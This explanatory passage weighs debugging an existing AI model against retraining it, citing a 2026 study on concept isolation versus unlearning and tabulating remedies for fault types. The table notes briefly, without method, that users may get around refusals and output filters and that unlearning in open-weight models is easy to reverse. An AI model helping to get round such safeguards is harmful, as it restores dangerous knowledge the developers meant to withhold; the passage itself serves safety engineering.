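Whether retraining is worthwhile depends partly on when somebody notices the problem. *Pristine Models* (2026) compares isolating unwanted concepts during the training of image generators with removing them afterwards, known as unlearning. Isolation eliminated the unwanted concepts and kept more of the useful ones. Its recall, the share of wanted images that a test recognised, was 0.72, against 0.56 for the best rival method. But the researchers expect developers to still need unlearning, because new restrictions can arise after a model is finished.

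The evidence on other faults is less direct, since few experiments repair the same fault both ways. The following comparison also draws on the separate records of editing, corrective training and repairs to released models:

| Fault | Debugging the existing model | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A few wrong facts | Put the right fact in the prompt or edit the weights, then check related facts | Costs far more than the fault justifies |
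| A fault that came with a recent update | Restore the previous version | Useful for keeping the rest of the update |
| A habit that developers can measure well | Corrective training, tested on situations unlike the examples | Worth including in the next model if the cause is known |
| Dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights stay private | Refusals and output filters help, but users may find ways around them | Filtering gives stronger protection |
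| Dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights anyone can download | Unlearning is easy to reverse | Filter the data or delete a removable module before release |
| A broad fault with an unknown cause | Patch the worst effects and look for the cause | May well reproduce the fault |

The two rows on dangerous knowledge differ because a company that keeps a model's weights private can stop users from retraining it. Once the company has published the weights, it cannot withdraw every copy, so a later repair reaches only people who choose to install it.

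Developers can also combine debugging with retraining, using small corrective-training experiments to test a suspected cause before paying for a full run. When the cause is unknown, these experiments are usually a better choice than a full run, because a new run on the same data and rewards recreates the conditions that produced the fault. Even if the fault disappears, the developer will not know whether it will return in the next run.
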